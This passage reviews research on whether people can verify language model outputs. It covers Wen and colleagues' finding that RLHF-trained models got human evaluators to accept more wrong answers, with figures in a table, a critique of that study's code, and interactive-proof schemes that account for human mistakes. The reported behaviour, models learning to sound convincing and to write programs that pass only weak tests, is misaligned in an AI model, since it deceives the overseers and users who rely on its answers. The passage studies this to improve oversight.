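In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They had the model's argument for one answer and the passage, which at about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) was far too long to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators stated their confidence that the model was right, and an answer counted as accepted only if that confidence was above 50%.

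| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. They had also dismissed trainee readers who blindly agreed with the model, which should have kept the rates down.

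They do not report false rejections, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the share of answers people misjudged from the share they approved cancels out the false acceptances, leaving the share of right answers accepted minus the share of right answers rejected. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so this difference barely changed. The model's accuracy also barely changed, so the false rejection rate was probably about the same as before, and nearly all the extra errors were false acceptances. The general reward model gives a similar result.

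When the reward model was trained on judgements of such arguments, the approval rate rose by only 6.0 points while the error rate rose by 15.6. If about half of the answers were right, the false rejection rate must have risen by roughly 10 points. These readers seem to have become worse at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones.

The programming reward shows how a weak check can lead to false acceptances. In a trial run, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on running tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58% of the full set.

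The problems came from APPS, the same collection on which Hammond and Adam-Day's model judges rejected too many programs. The students tended to accept too many, perhaps because a person who runs a few tests and sees them pass has a reason to accept the program.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, and false acceptances rose much less. Accuracy improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, which suggests people rejected more of the correct answers. On the reading task, the explanations were often too unconvincing for evaluators to decide, and an unsure verdict counted as a rejection. This somewhat supports the suspicion that solutions from a prover trained only for correctness cause false rejections.

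However, the size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reading experiment's code never showed the reward models the story. The code also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer to more than 85% of the questions. A model that can't work out the answer can raise its reward only by sounding right. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

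They did not repeat the human study or the other reading condition. Their criticism is about why the model became misleading and whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, so it doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after that happened. The flawed setup is closer to a prover–verifier game than the intended setup is, because a prover rewarded only for a weak verifier's score has much the same incentive.

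### People as verifiers in an interactive proof

Some researchers want to avoid this bias by making acceptance depend on specific checks, regardless of how convincing the argument sounds. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 proposal for questioning a language model, a claim must pass every check in a series long enough to keep the chance of a false acceptance below a chosen limit. To check a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, for example, the person might pick one requirement at random and compare the times with the original records. If the person runs out of rounds before completing the series, they reject the claim by default.

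Each check has a known chance *q* of letting a false claim through when the person performs it correctly. If the person does so with probability at least *c*, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). A true claim is certain to pass only when the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistake. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that any human mistake lets a false claim pass or makes a true claim fail.

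The table shows the result when each check catches a false claim half the time, false acceptance is limited to 5%, and the model always answers adequately.

| Person's reliability on each check | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

Human mistakes hardly affect the guarantee against false acceptance, because a few more checks make up for them. Almost all the harm they can do is to cause false rejections. The procedure therefore tends toward false rejection, unlike people in the experiments, who tended toward false acceptance.

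Fatigue is harder to handle. The group's earlier work assumed that the person finds errors before fatigue sets in. In *Trust but Verify*, a dialogue that reaches the limit without a verdict ends in a "fatigue rejection". The 2026 version no longer assumes that people never make mistakes, and lets their reliability depend on their expertise, the difficulty of the check and the effort they can spend on it. But it still requires a minimum reliability for each round, set in advance, and still assumes that someone who runs out of energy will reject the claim. Wen and colleagues' readers used their full three minutes and could say they were unsure, yet they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained.

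Neither of these studies measured either error in people. Both used language models in place of the human verifier, and *Trust but Verify* reports precision and the share of questions accepted but deliberately omits recall. People may not carry out small checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.
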